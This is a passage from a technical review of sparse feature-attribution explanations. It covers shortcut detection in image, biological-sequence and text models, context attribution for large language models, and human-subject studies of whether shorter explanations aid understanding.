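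The score is positive if a small training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image, and negative if it would increase that error. The method then takes the derivative of $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training image to show which pixels the connection depends on. In the sheep example, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps marked the squares.

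In a larger test on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George added a colored patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, then added the same patch to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger share of the top-scoring 10% of pixels in the training images fell inside the patch.

They also tested the pixel scores by keeping only the top-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels, replacing the rest with the dataset average, and taking one training step on the result. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% of pixels. The advantage was still clear when they kept 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%.

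Training feature attribution requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The reviewer must also choose which prediction to investigate, although an incorrect one is an obvious place to start.

### Vision transformers and medical images

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) searched for shortcuts already present in ImageNet. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so the researchers could remove a token instead of painting over its patch, which avoids much of the missingness bias that masking causes. They removed each of the 196 tokens in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell.

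They then compared the influence of tokens outside the object's bounding box with that of tokens inside it. One index divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. Values above 1 suggest that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

An index based on average influence can miss a small shortcut that an index based on maximum influence detects. Suppose the box contains 50 tokens with an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. Of the 146 tokens outside, one covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.10, while the others have none. Dividing the outside value by the inside value gives 0.07 for the averages, which looks harmless, and 2 for the maximums. Kang and colleagues found that the index of maximums revealed strong signals such as watermarks. For small shortcuts like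 this, a short list of the highest scores is more useful than an average over the whole map.

Three transformers had the same architecture but different training methods. On images that all three classified correctly, the average index of maximums was 0.64 for ordinary training with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which both first learn from unlabeled images. Training can therefore affect how a network uses the surroundings even when the architecture stays the same.

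A high index doesn't always mean a shortcut. Space bars, hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had some of the highest values, and some of these objects are so small that they fill a single token. In other images, the annotators' box missed part of the object. Because the method removes one token at a time, it can miss shortcuts, like the watermark on the boat, that duplicate other evidence.

Kang and colleagues also applied the method to transformers that classify breast masses on mammograms. The influential tokens lay in the breast in some images and outside it in others, for example in fat tissue of the chest. These are selected examples, so they show that the method can give reason to question a model, but not how often it would find a fault.

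In medical images, people may not be able to see a shortcut even when a map marks it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible shortcuts, such as surgical skin markings and chest drains, but also cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from scans where experts could see no sign of it. In an earlier study, the same researchers compared maps for predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with maps for predicting sex or race. Where the maps agreed, the disease classifier might be using demographic cues. Like Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, this comparison doesn't depend on a person recognizing the marked feature.

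*RoentMod* (2025) raises the further difficulty that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts, and instead generates edited chest X-rays to test classifiers directly. Sparse maps would make each review quicker, but someone would still have to notice the pattern across many patients. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines a different use, in which scores computed from the maps help separate a classifier's correct findings from its wrong ones. Such a score could flag a suspicious X-ray without identifying the shortcut behind the error.

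### Whether anyone has tested sparsity by itself

None of these experiments kept the network and attribution method fixed while varying only how much of the map reviewers saw and measuring how often they found the shortcut. There may be no published study of image models that does this. The methods compared above differ in more than sparsity, for example in how they compute their scores, so the comparisons can't show whether sparsity itself helps or hurts.

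A few studies come close to testing whether a map's sparsity affects how well people detect shortcuts in image models. Carter and colleagues showed people 5%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, but asked them to name the object, not the shortcut. Bacha and George varied the share of pixels they kept, but measured the effect on the network's error. Zhou and colleagues point out that marking too few features risks missing important ones and marking too many obscures the model's reasoning, but they varied this number only for text. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning, which removes part of a network's weights, made its saliency maps sparser and more faithful. But pruning changes the network as well as the map, and the study measured faithfulness and coherence, not the detection of shortcuts.

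The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one network that depends on a planted artifact and one that doesn't, compute a single map for each image, and show each group of reviewers either the full map or only the top 1%, 5% or 20% of its scores. They would then count how often each group named the artifact for the dependent network and how often it wrongly did so for the clean one. The artifacts should include a small tag and a blurred background, since a cut-off that works for the tag may remove nearly all trace of the blur.

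## What sparse explanations show and miss in text and biological sequence models

Sparse explanations are easier to check against outside knowledge in sequence models than in image models. Anyone can read a handful of words, and biologists can compare a short run of DNA letters with patterns they know from experiments, but scattered pixels are hard to interpret even when a few are enough for a network's prediction. Sparse explanations of sequence models still leave out redundant evidence.

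### Minimal sets and known DNA motifs

A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA and helps switch genes on or off. It binds most readily to places with a particular short pattern of letters, or motif. Carter and colleagues took 422 datasets, each listing 101-letter DNA sequences that one transcription factor does or doesn't bind, and trained a convolutional network on each. They ran SIS on the test sequences in the top 10% for predicted binding, and masked a letter by giving A, C, G and T a probability of 1/4 each.

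They compared the resulting sets with motifs from JASPAR, a public database that gives the probability $M_i(j)$ of each letter $j$ at each position $i$ of a motif. With $R_i(j)$ for the same probability in the explanation, the distance between the two is:

$$\sum_i \sum_j R_i(j) \ln \frac{R_i(j)}{M_i(j)}$$

An explanation can't do well on this measure just by being short, because leaving out motif positions also adds to the distance. Marking a letter outside the motif adds 1.39, while leaving out a position where the motif has one letter with probability 0.97 and the other three with probability 0.01 each adds 2.08.

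The SIS sets were significantly closer to the motifs than explanations from every other method tested. Carter and colleagues shortened several of the other explanations to the length of the SIS sets, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. When they instead required integrated gradients explanations to be sufficient, those explanations became much longer.

A match with JASPAR motifs is stronger evidence for minimal sets than a match with human outlines of objects, because the motifs come from biology rather than from people's guesses about what a network should look at. Scoring explanations this way still assumes that an accurate network must have learned the motif. If a network recognized bound sequences by their overall mix of letters, an accurate explanation of it would score badly. But SIS has no access to JASPAR, so it would be unlikely to find the motifs if the networks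 didn't use them.

A single set may show only part of a motif, so a biologist who looked at one sequence could mistake that part for the whole. For one transcription factor, Carter and colleagues grouped the sets from all its sequences by how many letters must be changed, added or removed to turn one set into another. They found two clusters, which covered different parts of the same motif.

### Binding sites that sparse masks miss

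SIS generally found only one sufficient set per DNA sequence, but the sequence could still contain a second, weaker binding site. A weak site might not reach the threshold, which was the 90th percentile of each network's predictions. The networks also kept only the best match for each learned pattern, so a weaker match for the same pattern had no effect while the stronger one was present.

The boat's watermark posed the same problem when it fell just short of the threshold. In DNA, the weak site that the explanation leaves out matters if a mutation destroys the strong one. If the weak site alone gives an output of 0.7, the output would fall only to 0.7, but a biologist who had seen only the strong site would expect a much larger drop.

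Redundancy also occurs between equally strong signals. In messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein, the letters AUG form a start codon, where the cell can begin reading. An extra start codon ahead of the main one can suppress production of the protein. Linder, La Fleur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks* (2022), describe a case with two extra start codons, either of which is enough to suppress production. Changing one letter at a time would make both seem unimportant.

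An inclusion mask keeps the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction, while an occlusion mask hides the smallest set whose loss destroys it. If either of two start codons is enough for the prediction, the inclusion mask shows only one, but the occlusion mask has to hide both. If the prediction needs two features together, the inclusion mask shows both and the occlusion mask hides only one.

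The two masks together can still miss evidence when minimal sets overlap, as they do in the spam message. The same can happen in RNA, where an extra start codon followed by a matching stop codon suppresses the protein, but neither codon does so alone. With two start codons and one stop codon, both minimal sets contain the stop codon, so SIS would find only one of them. Linder and colleagues let the user exclude individual positions instead. Excluding only the first start codon leaves the stop codon available, so their method can find the second pair.

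### Scrambler networks and the price of sparsity

Linder and colleagues find these masks with a Scrambler, a neural network that gives each position a score $s$. Low-scoring positions receive random letters. If all four letters are equally common in the background data, the original letter appears with probability $e^s/(e^s+3)$, which is 25% at a score of 0 and 87% at a score of 3. For an inclusion mask, training minimizes:

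$$\text{change in prediction} + \lambda\,(t - C)^2$$

Here $C$ is the average information the mask keeps per position, $t$ is the target for $C$, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly the Scrambler must meet that target.

The choice of $\lambda$ changed the explanation of a human genetic variant. The variant creates an extra start codon in a sequence where another element already suppresses the protein, so the prediction stays the same. The Scrambler marked both elements with $\lambda = 1$ but only the new start codon with $\lambda = 10$. That codon is enough to explain the low output, but a reader could easily conclude that the variant caused the low output.

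The fixed target also led the Scrambler to mark a fourth letter next to the three that mattered. Sequences differ in how many letters are important, but the target pushed all of them towards a similar amount of information. Adjusting the scores separately for each sequence removed the extra letter.

*Deciphering the impact of genetic variation on human polyadenylation using APARENT2* (2022) adapts the method to explain how a mutation changes a prediction. The adapted method always keeps the mutated position and searches for the other letters needed to reproduce the change. The mutated position would be enough if letters acted independently, but when they interact, the mask may also have to keep distant motifs.

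Sparse masks preserved a lot of information on polyadenylation, the process by which a cell cuts an RNA molecule and adds a tail. Predictions on scrambled sequences closely matched the original predictions ($R^2 = 0.85$), even though the masks kept an average of only 0.25 of the possible 2 bits per position. The top 5% of letters also worked fairly well on a different network, trained on mouse data. Predictions from those letters alone had a rank correlation of 0.67 with that network's original predictions. Integrated gradients reached 0.66, so this result is only partly due to the Scrambler. The pixel sets from CIFAR-10 transferred much less well.

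Linder and colleagues found that masking with average values gave poor explanations for pairs of designed proteins, although Carter and colleagues had used a form of this masking successfully on DNA. SIS also did worse than the Scrambler when it replaced masked residues with random ones, and it needed about 70 times as many model runs to reach comparable quality.

Which residues belong on a short list also depends on the question. One Scrambler was given both proteins in a pair. In a computer simulation, replacing its eight highest-scoring residues weakened the pair's binding more than replacing those other methods chose. Another Scrambler was given one protein at a time and was better at finding the hydrogen-bonding residues that determine which partners a protein can bind.

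### Long antibodies and short peptides

The computational biologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed also compares maps across predictions. Models in this field estimate how well one antibody binds to several target molecules, and the biologist wants to know which parts of the antibody matter for each target.

Minimal sets can make this comparison unreliable. Suppose either residue A or residue B alone is enough for a positive prediction for each of two targets. A search could return A for the first target and B for the second. The antibody would then seem to bind them in different ways, although the same residues are sufficient for both. Testing each set on the other target would reveal this and takes only two more model runs.

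There is little reason to accept this risk for inputs of nine amino acids. They are short enough to read in full and have only 512 subsets, so a program can run the model on every subset, list all the minimal sufficient sets and calculate exact Shapley values for the chosen masking method. Testing every subset is impossible for an antibody with hundreds of residues.

### Beer reviews and general praise

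Carter and colleagues also tested SIS on beer reviews, using an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to predict each beer's aroma rating. In one enthusiastic review, SIS found three separate sets of words, each enough for the LSTM to predict a high rating with everything else masked. Most reviews had only one or two such sets.

The median SIS explanation covered 3.9% of a review, compared with 7.7% for integrated gradients and 7.2% for LIME when those methods also had to produce sufficient sets. The longest SIS explanation covered 17% of the text, while the longest from the other two covered 90% and 84%. All these sets passed the same sufficiency test, so SIS saved reading time on these reviews.

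Sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma often weren't enough for the LSTM to make a similar prediction. For one review, it predicted a rating of 0.93 from the full text but only about 0.62 from the marked sentences alone. An explanation made up of those sentences would have looked right to a person but left out much of what the LSTM used.

The minimal sets also helped compare models. Carter and colleagues trained a text CNN, which detects patterns in windows of three words, and its accuracy was close to the LSTM's. They clustered the sets from both models. "Delicious" and "very nice" formed clusters that came entirely from the CNN, while 70% of the sets in a cluster around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. "Delicious" is about taste, so it's a questionable reason for a high aroma rating.

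Here short explanations revealed a likely shortcut that wasn't visible in the accuracy figures, and nobody had to suspect it in advance. The contrast between the models is less clear than these examples suggest. A cluster of general praise such as "great" and "amazing" was far larger, and 21% of its sets came from the LSTM. The four most common sets in the "complex aroma" cluster together occurred only eight times. These percentages also depend on how many sets each model contributed.

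The LSTM may also have learned a shortcut. One small cluster of explanations for its negative aroma ratings included "rice rice" and "budweiser rice", which suggests it associated certain kinds of beer with poor ratings.

### Questions that shrink to one word

Some minimal explanations of text are as puzzling as scattered pixels. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted an unimportant word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They estimated each word's importance from gradients and followed several possible deletions at once to find very short inputs.

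In one case, the model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The researchers tried three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They also asked people to do the tasks using the shortened inputs. The table includes a later attempt to correct the models by fine-tuning them.

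| Task | Average words left: original / fine-tuned model | Human score: full input / original model's reduced input / fine-tuned model's reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 / 5.0 | 80.6 / 31.7 / 51.6 |
| Natural language inference | 1.5 / 2.2 | 69.3 / 47.0 / 48.9 |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 / 2.9 | 76.1 / 40.6 / 51.9 |

The inference scores are averages over the three labels. The paragraph scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

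Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, image or first sentence intact, so these reduced inputs are not sufficient sets for the whole input. When the question was reduced to "did", the model could still find a likely answer in the paragraph while making little use of the question.

In text, the words missing from a sparse explanation can help a reader spot a model's fault. One question asked where the Broncos had practiced for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph gave different locations for the Broncos and the Panthers. The model kept its answer and high confidence when the reduced question omitted "Broncos", so it wasn't using the name that identified the right team.

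A word like "did" reveals much less about how the model handles the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute these results partly to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be uncertain about meaningless input. But another model also made the same prediction on 81.3% of 150 shortened inference examples, compared with about a third expected by chance. Feng and colleagues also cite evidence that the second sentences in this dataset contain cues to the label, which both models may have learned.

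Marking more words would not have been a reliable alternative. In another question, deleting one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important remaining word to the least important. The first map correctly showed the effect of deleting each word on its own, but it was a poor guide to the effect of deleting several.

To fix the models, Feng and colleagues trained them to be accurate on ordinary inputs $x$ and uncertain on reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$. They maximized:

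$$\sum \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Entropy $H$ is highest when all answers are equally likely. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and "did" became "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't help.

### Models that select words before predicting

A different approach limits the model's input. A selector chooses some words from the text, called a *rationale*, and a predictor receives only those words. In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced an influential version that trains both networks together without labels for which words matter.

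If $z_i$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 otherwise, two limits keep the rationale short and readable:

$$\sum_i z_i \le s, \qquad \sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}| \le c$$

Training penalizes the selector for exceeding either of two limits. The first is on the number of words it selects. The second is on how often the selection starts or stops, which favors phrases over isolated words.

The predictor can't use unselected words directly, but they can still affect its prediction because the selector receives the whole text and can base its choice on them. The selector can also encode the answer in its choice of words, as described for image models.

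Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, address this by adding a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. With $L_p$ for the main predictor's error, $L_c$ for the complement predictor's error and $h$ for the gap required between them, the selector pays an extra penalty:

$$L_g = \max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0)$$

Suppose $L_p = 0.3$ and $h = 0.5$. If the unselected words are still informative and $L_c = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero once $L_c$ reaches 0.8. The penalty therefore favors a selector that moves predictive words into the rationale.

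Yu and colleagues tested this on short beer reviews and on sentences where the model classified the relation between two words. Rationales averaged eight words in the reviews and six in the sentences. They also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text, which makes it easier to encode the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Selector | Reviews: selected words | Reviews: words left out | Relations: selected words | Relations: words left out |
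|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Original method with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Predicts the label first, with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |
| Entire text selected | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |

The third row shows why a sufficient rationale can be a bad explanation. The words the selector chose gave nearly the same accuracy as a full review, but so did the words it left out. For one negative review, it chose a full stop with "looks", and "no" twice. With complement control, it chose phrases such as "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

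Even with complement control, the selector missed some of the evidence in the reviews. The unselected words still gave an accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 51.3% when no words were left. In a separate test, people who saw only the unselected words identified the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original method and 50% expected by chance. The selector could choose only about eight words, so it may have had to leave some evidence out.

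The control can also reveal shortcuts. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, "software" and "company" were enough to identify their relation. The selector with complement control also marked "working" and "loans". Yu and colleagues suggest that such words may happen to correlate with labels in the dataset. A developer looking for shortcuts would want to see "loans", but including it also lets the predictor use it, so the control may strengthen the shortcut it reveals.

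### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in movie reviews and online comments to test saliency maps against a known answer. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single special word determines the label.
- A special word determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- Two special words determine the label by their order.

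They added the altered examples to ordinary training data and checked that the models had learned the rule. LSTM and BERT classifiers got at least 99.7% of new examples with the shortcut right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. (BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018.)

One of their measures, precision at $k$, is the share of the $k$ shortcut words that appear among the top $k$ words in the map. The other, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the shortcut words, averaged over examples. If a shortcut has two words and a map ranks them first and ninth, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 9. A reader who sees only the top five words will find one of the two shortcut words and may think it is the whole rule.

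Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of saliency methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the decision to shorten the map. In one ordinary movie review, one method gave the name "Eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

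Multi-word shortcuts also occur naturally. Bastings and colleagues cite work showing that when a movie review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers learned to largely ignore the rest of the review. A short map would make this obvious if it kept the whole phrase, but not if it kept only "3".

### Checking suspected shortcuts

Some shortcuts don't correspond to particular words. In natural language inference, a model may predict that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. A saliency map could highlight the shared words, but a reader would still have to work out that the overlap mattered rather than the words themselves.

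*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for such patterns directly. A language model proposes shortcuts as short programs that return true or false for any text, and statistical tests select those that predict a label in the training data. Another language model then edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers check whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls.

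Tests on an inference dataset confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 suspected shortcuts and that RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on 6 of 10. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with contradiction in the data, but the tests did not confirm that either model relied on it. A reviewer who looked only at the dataset would have wrongly flagged this pattern as a shortcut the models used.

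None of the 13 testable patterns in movie reviews passed, but the classifier may still have used sentiment words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so replacing one negative word with another could leave the prediction unchanged.

These tests provide better evidence of reliance than masking does, because the edited text still reads like ordinary language. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can change more than the intended pattern, and that removing several patterns together can exaggerate the effect of each. Their method also misses shortcuts that a simple program can't express, such as topic or style, though saliency maps could still suggest candidates.

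### Sparse attribution for large language models

Attribution for large language models often means finding which sentences in the prompt led to a given response. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random groups of sentences and records how the language model's probability of producing the original response changes. It then fits a linear model with one weight per sentence and penalizes the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes many of them to zero.

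*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs with different sentences removed. ContextCite estimates a weight for each sentence, so a typical conversation has more weights than runs, and many combinations of weights can fit the results equally well. The resulting map can therefore be sparse because of how ContextCite chooses among these combinations, and not because the language model used few sentences.

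Suppose two sentences are both present in one run and both absent in a second, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit exactly. The absolute values in each pair sum to 1, so the L1 penalty is the same for all three. A map that marks only one sentence might look cleaner, but it fits the two runs no better than a map that marks both.

More runs would help, but each one requires the language model to process the conversation again. *Tokengeist* notes that methods based on attention, the model's internal weighting of earlier text, need only one run. *Tokengeist* also applies attribution repeatedly, tracing a response to its sources and then those sources to earlier parts of the conversation. If a sparse map leaves out a source at one step, the search may never reach the text that source came from.

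To measure how much information a sparse map loses, researchers could remove new random groups of sentences and compare how well sparse and dense weights predict the change in the model's output. The test should include prompts that state the same fact twice. If either copy is enough, averaging over the four combinations of keeping or removing each copy gives each a weight of 0.5, so a map that marks only one has lost information. Shapley values give the same split, and *TokenShapley* (2025) applies them to individual tokens, which are words or word fragments.

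Neither approach handles a kind of redundancy that is rare in image and DNA classifiers. A language model's prompt may repeat a fact that the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when this happens. If the model gives the same answer with the same confidence with or without the sentence stating that fact, the sentence's Shapley value is zero and the smallest sufficient set of sentences is empty, even if the model used the sentence when it was present.

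Masking the prompt can't remove what the model learned in training. An auditor could instead change the fact in the sentence and see whether the answer changes with it. If the answer does change, the model can use the sentence, but this doesn't show how much it relied on the original sentence.

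## Whether people understand a model better from shorter explanations

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Designers often assume that shorter explanations help more. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of pruned networks for vehicles, uses the Gini index to measure how sparse saliency maps are and links higher sparsity to "more comprehensible and human-friendly explanations". But the index measures only the map, so it can't show whether people understand the model better.

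Experiments with people measure four outcomes: whether they like an explanation, how fast they can use it, how well they can predict the model from it, and whether they catch the model's errors. Shorter explanations save time, and people tend to find them easier to use. They also make a model easier to predict if the model is as simple as the explanation suggests. There is little evidence that they help people catch errors.

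### Judging a review from a tenth of its words

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested rationales of different lengths on people. Their model, LimitedInk, consists of a selector and a predictor like those in the previous section, but the user sets the length of the rationale. For a text of $n$ words and a target of $k$, training adds two penalties to the prediction error:

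$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| + \lambda_2\, \big\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - \hat{m} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $m_i$ is the mask value of word $i$, and $\hat{m}$ is a list of $n-k$ zeros followed by $k$ ones. The first penalty favors unbroken phrases. The second, a length penalty that comes from Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's fixed-size image masks, pushes the $k$ highest mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. With four words and $k = 2$, the masks (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) both have a length penalty of 0.6. But the sum in the first penalty is 0.8 for the first mask, where the two high values are adjacent, and 2.0 for the second, where they are separated.

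Shen and colleagues trained five versions, which kept 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. They took 100 movie reviews that the model had classified correctly and replaced everything outside the rationales with ellipses of random length. People then guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. For comparison, others saw randomly chosen words from the same reviews, matched for total length and number of separate passages.

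The researchers divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups so that nobody would see two versions of the same review. Of these workers, 110 took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments. Each assignment covered five reviews.

When people saw only 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. Longer rationales did better than random words. The table shows F1 scores for negative reviews, which combine the share of negative reviews that people recognized with the share of their "negative" answers that were right.

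| Share of text shown | LimitedInk | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people have most of the information they need at around 40% of the text, while earlier studies of the same dataset mostly extracted 10–30%.

The result at 10% shows that the shortest rationales were no better than random words, but not that they were worse. The significant difference that Shen and colleagues report ($p = 0.02$) is in which labels people chose, not in how often they were right.

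The study also provides less evidence about how well people understand a model than its title suggests. It covers one dataset and one way of extracting rationales. The model was right about all 100 reviews, so anyone who worked out the reviewer's opinion could match its prediction without knowing anything about the model. Each rationale length also came from a separately trained version, so the 10% and 50% rationales explain different models.

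The biggest difference from a heat map is that people couldn't see the rest of the text. People who tried to recognize images from 5% of their pixels couldn't see the rest of the image either. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a selector picks out "life-affirming" but not the word "not" before it. Someone who sees only the selected words will misread the review, but someone who sees them highlighted in the full text can notice that the model missed the negation, which is what a developer needs to know.

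### What readers make of unmarked features

Readers may discount unmarked features even when they can see them. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs and the network's answers for them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, made with a method that traces the output score back through the network's layers to the pixels. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

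People with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without ($p = 0.045$). The maps had a much larger effect on which features people thought the network used. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of the features named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without. For horses, people with maps named the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and the background and color less often.

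A saliency map has no good way to mark overall color or contrast, because these don't belong to any particular pixel. A sparse map also leaves out things it could have marked, such as the snow around the husky. If readers assume the model didn't use the unmarked parts of the image, they won't think to test whether the snow matters.

This experiment doesn't prove that readers do so. The figures are shares of everything a person named, so the share for color would drop if someone mentioned color as often as before but added legs and tail. Alqaraawi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the maps drew attention away from other attributes.

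People also guess at what an explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where users infer something false that the explanation never stated. It proposes pairing explanations so that one compensates for the other, much as a SIS-collection can show the watermark in a boat image as well as the hull.

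People can also misread a map that leaves the whole picture visible and marks it in full. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", which introduced TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, describes an experiment with networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each image had a caption written in it. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was often or always a random word. Testing the networks on images without captions gave an estimate of how much each one relied on the picture.

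They then showed 50 people integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of the networks. Each person saw four images at a time with their maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People got the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but people who saw maps from one network thought the caption mattered more.

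The developers didn't vary how much the maps marked, so we can't tell from this test whether sparser maps would have done better. But the results do show that people can still misread a map when the image is visible or when the map looks cleaner, as SmoothGrad's does.

### Speed and preference

The clearest benefit of shorter explanations is that people can use them faster. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. The system recommended meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. People used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, to check a recommendation, and to decide whether changing one fact would change the answer.

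Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, or 8–9 seconds between the shortest and longest rule sets. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. In both settings, people rated longer rule sets as significantly harder to use, with a difference of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between 2-line and 10-line sets. Length had no significant effect on accuracy.

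Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so a harder task may have slowed them down without making them less accurate. They also analyzed only the people who passed a set of practice questions, 128 of the 300 recruited for the two experiments on length. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of this work, reports similar effects on time and satisfaction, and a slight tendency for accuracy to fall as explanations got longer.

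Each new concept that people had to work out added about 6 seconds, and the number of lines wasn't the main source of difficulty. Giving these concepts their own names and lines made the other lines simpler but slowed people down by 8–13 seconds, compared with leaving the concepts inside longer lines.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, preference largely followed speed, but the participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner. Bhusal and colleagues went beyond computed measures and asked people whether their smoothed maps seemed more sufficient and trustworthy. A map can seem sufficient to a reader while leaving out a shortcut the model uses, because the map doesn't show what it omits.

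### Predicting what the model will do

The best evidence that short explanations help people predict a model's output comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Each person's model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some people saw how much each feature added to the price, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction on ordinary apartments.

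People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed the model's predictions most accurately, and those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who saw no workings. Both results held in a repeat of the experiment with prices typical of the whole country instead of New York. The short explanation may also have been easy to remember, since people in a pilot who had seen it made first guesses closer to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction.

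These short explanations left nothing out, because the model used only two features. Lage and colleagues' rule sets were also complete descriptions. A minimal sufficient set, however, can omit evidence, such as the boat's watermark, that would determine the label of another image.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested explanations that left out information, and distinguished how accurate an explanation is from how much of the system it covers. Seventeen people listened to songs chosen by a music recommender and, after each one, said why they thought the recommender had chosen it. The recommender based its choices on similar listeners' favorite artists and on 100 decision trees that used features such as tempo and loudness.

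One group received explanations with high accuracy and high coverage, including a flowchart of the whole process, the system's confidence and 15 similar listeners. A second group received equally accurate descriptions of the decision trees, but no flowchart or confidence figure and only five similar listeners. A third received explanations with high coverage but a much simpler account of the trees that mentioned one feature per song. The fourth group's explanations had intermediate accuracy and coverage.

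The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. They expected the middle group to do best, but three of the top four scores came from the group with the most accurate and extensive explanations. The group with accurate but partial explanations, which were the closest to a sparse map, had some of the lowest scores. People in the two groups whose explanations covered the most also thought the explanations were more worth the effort.

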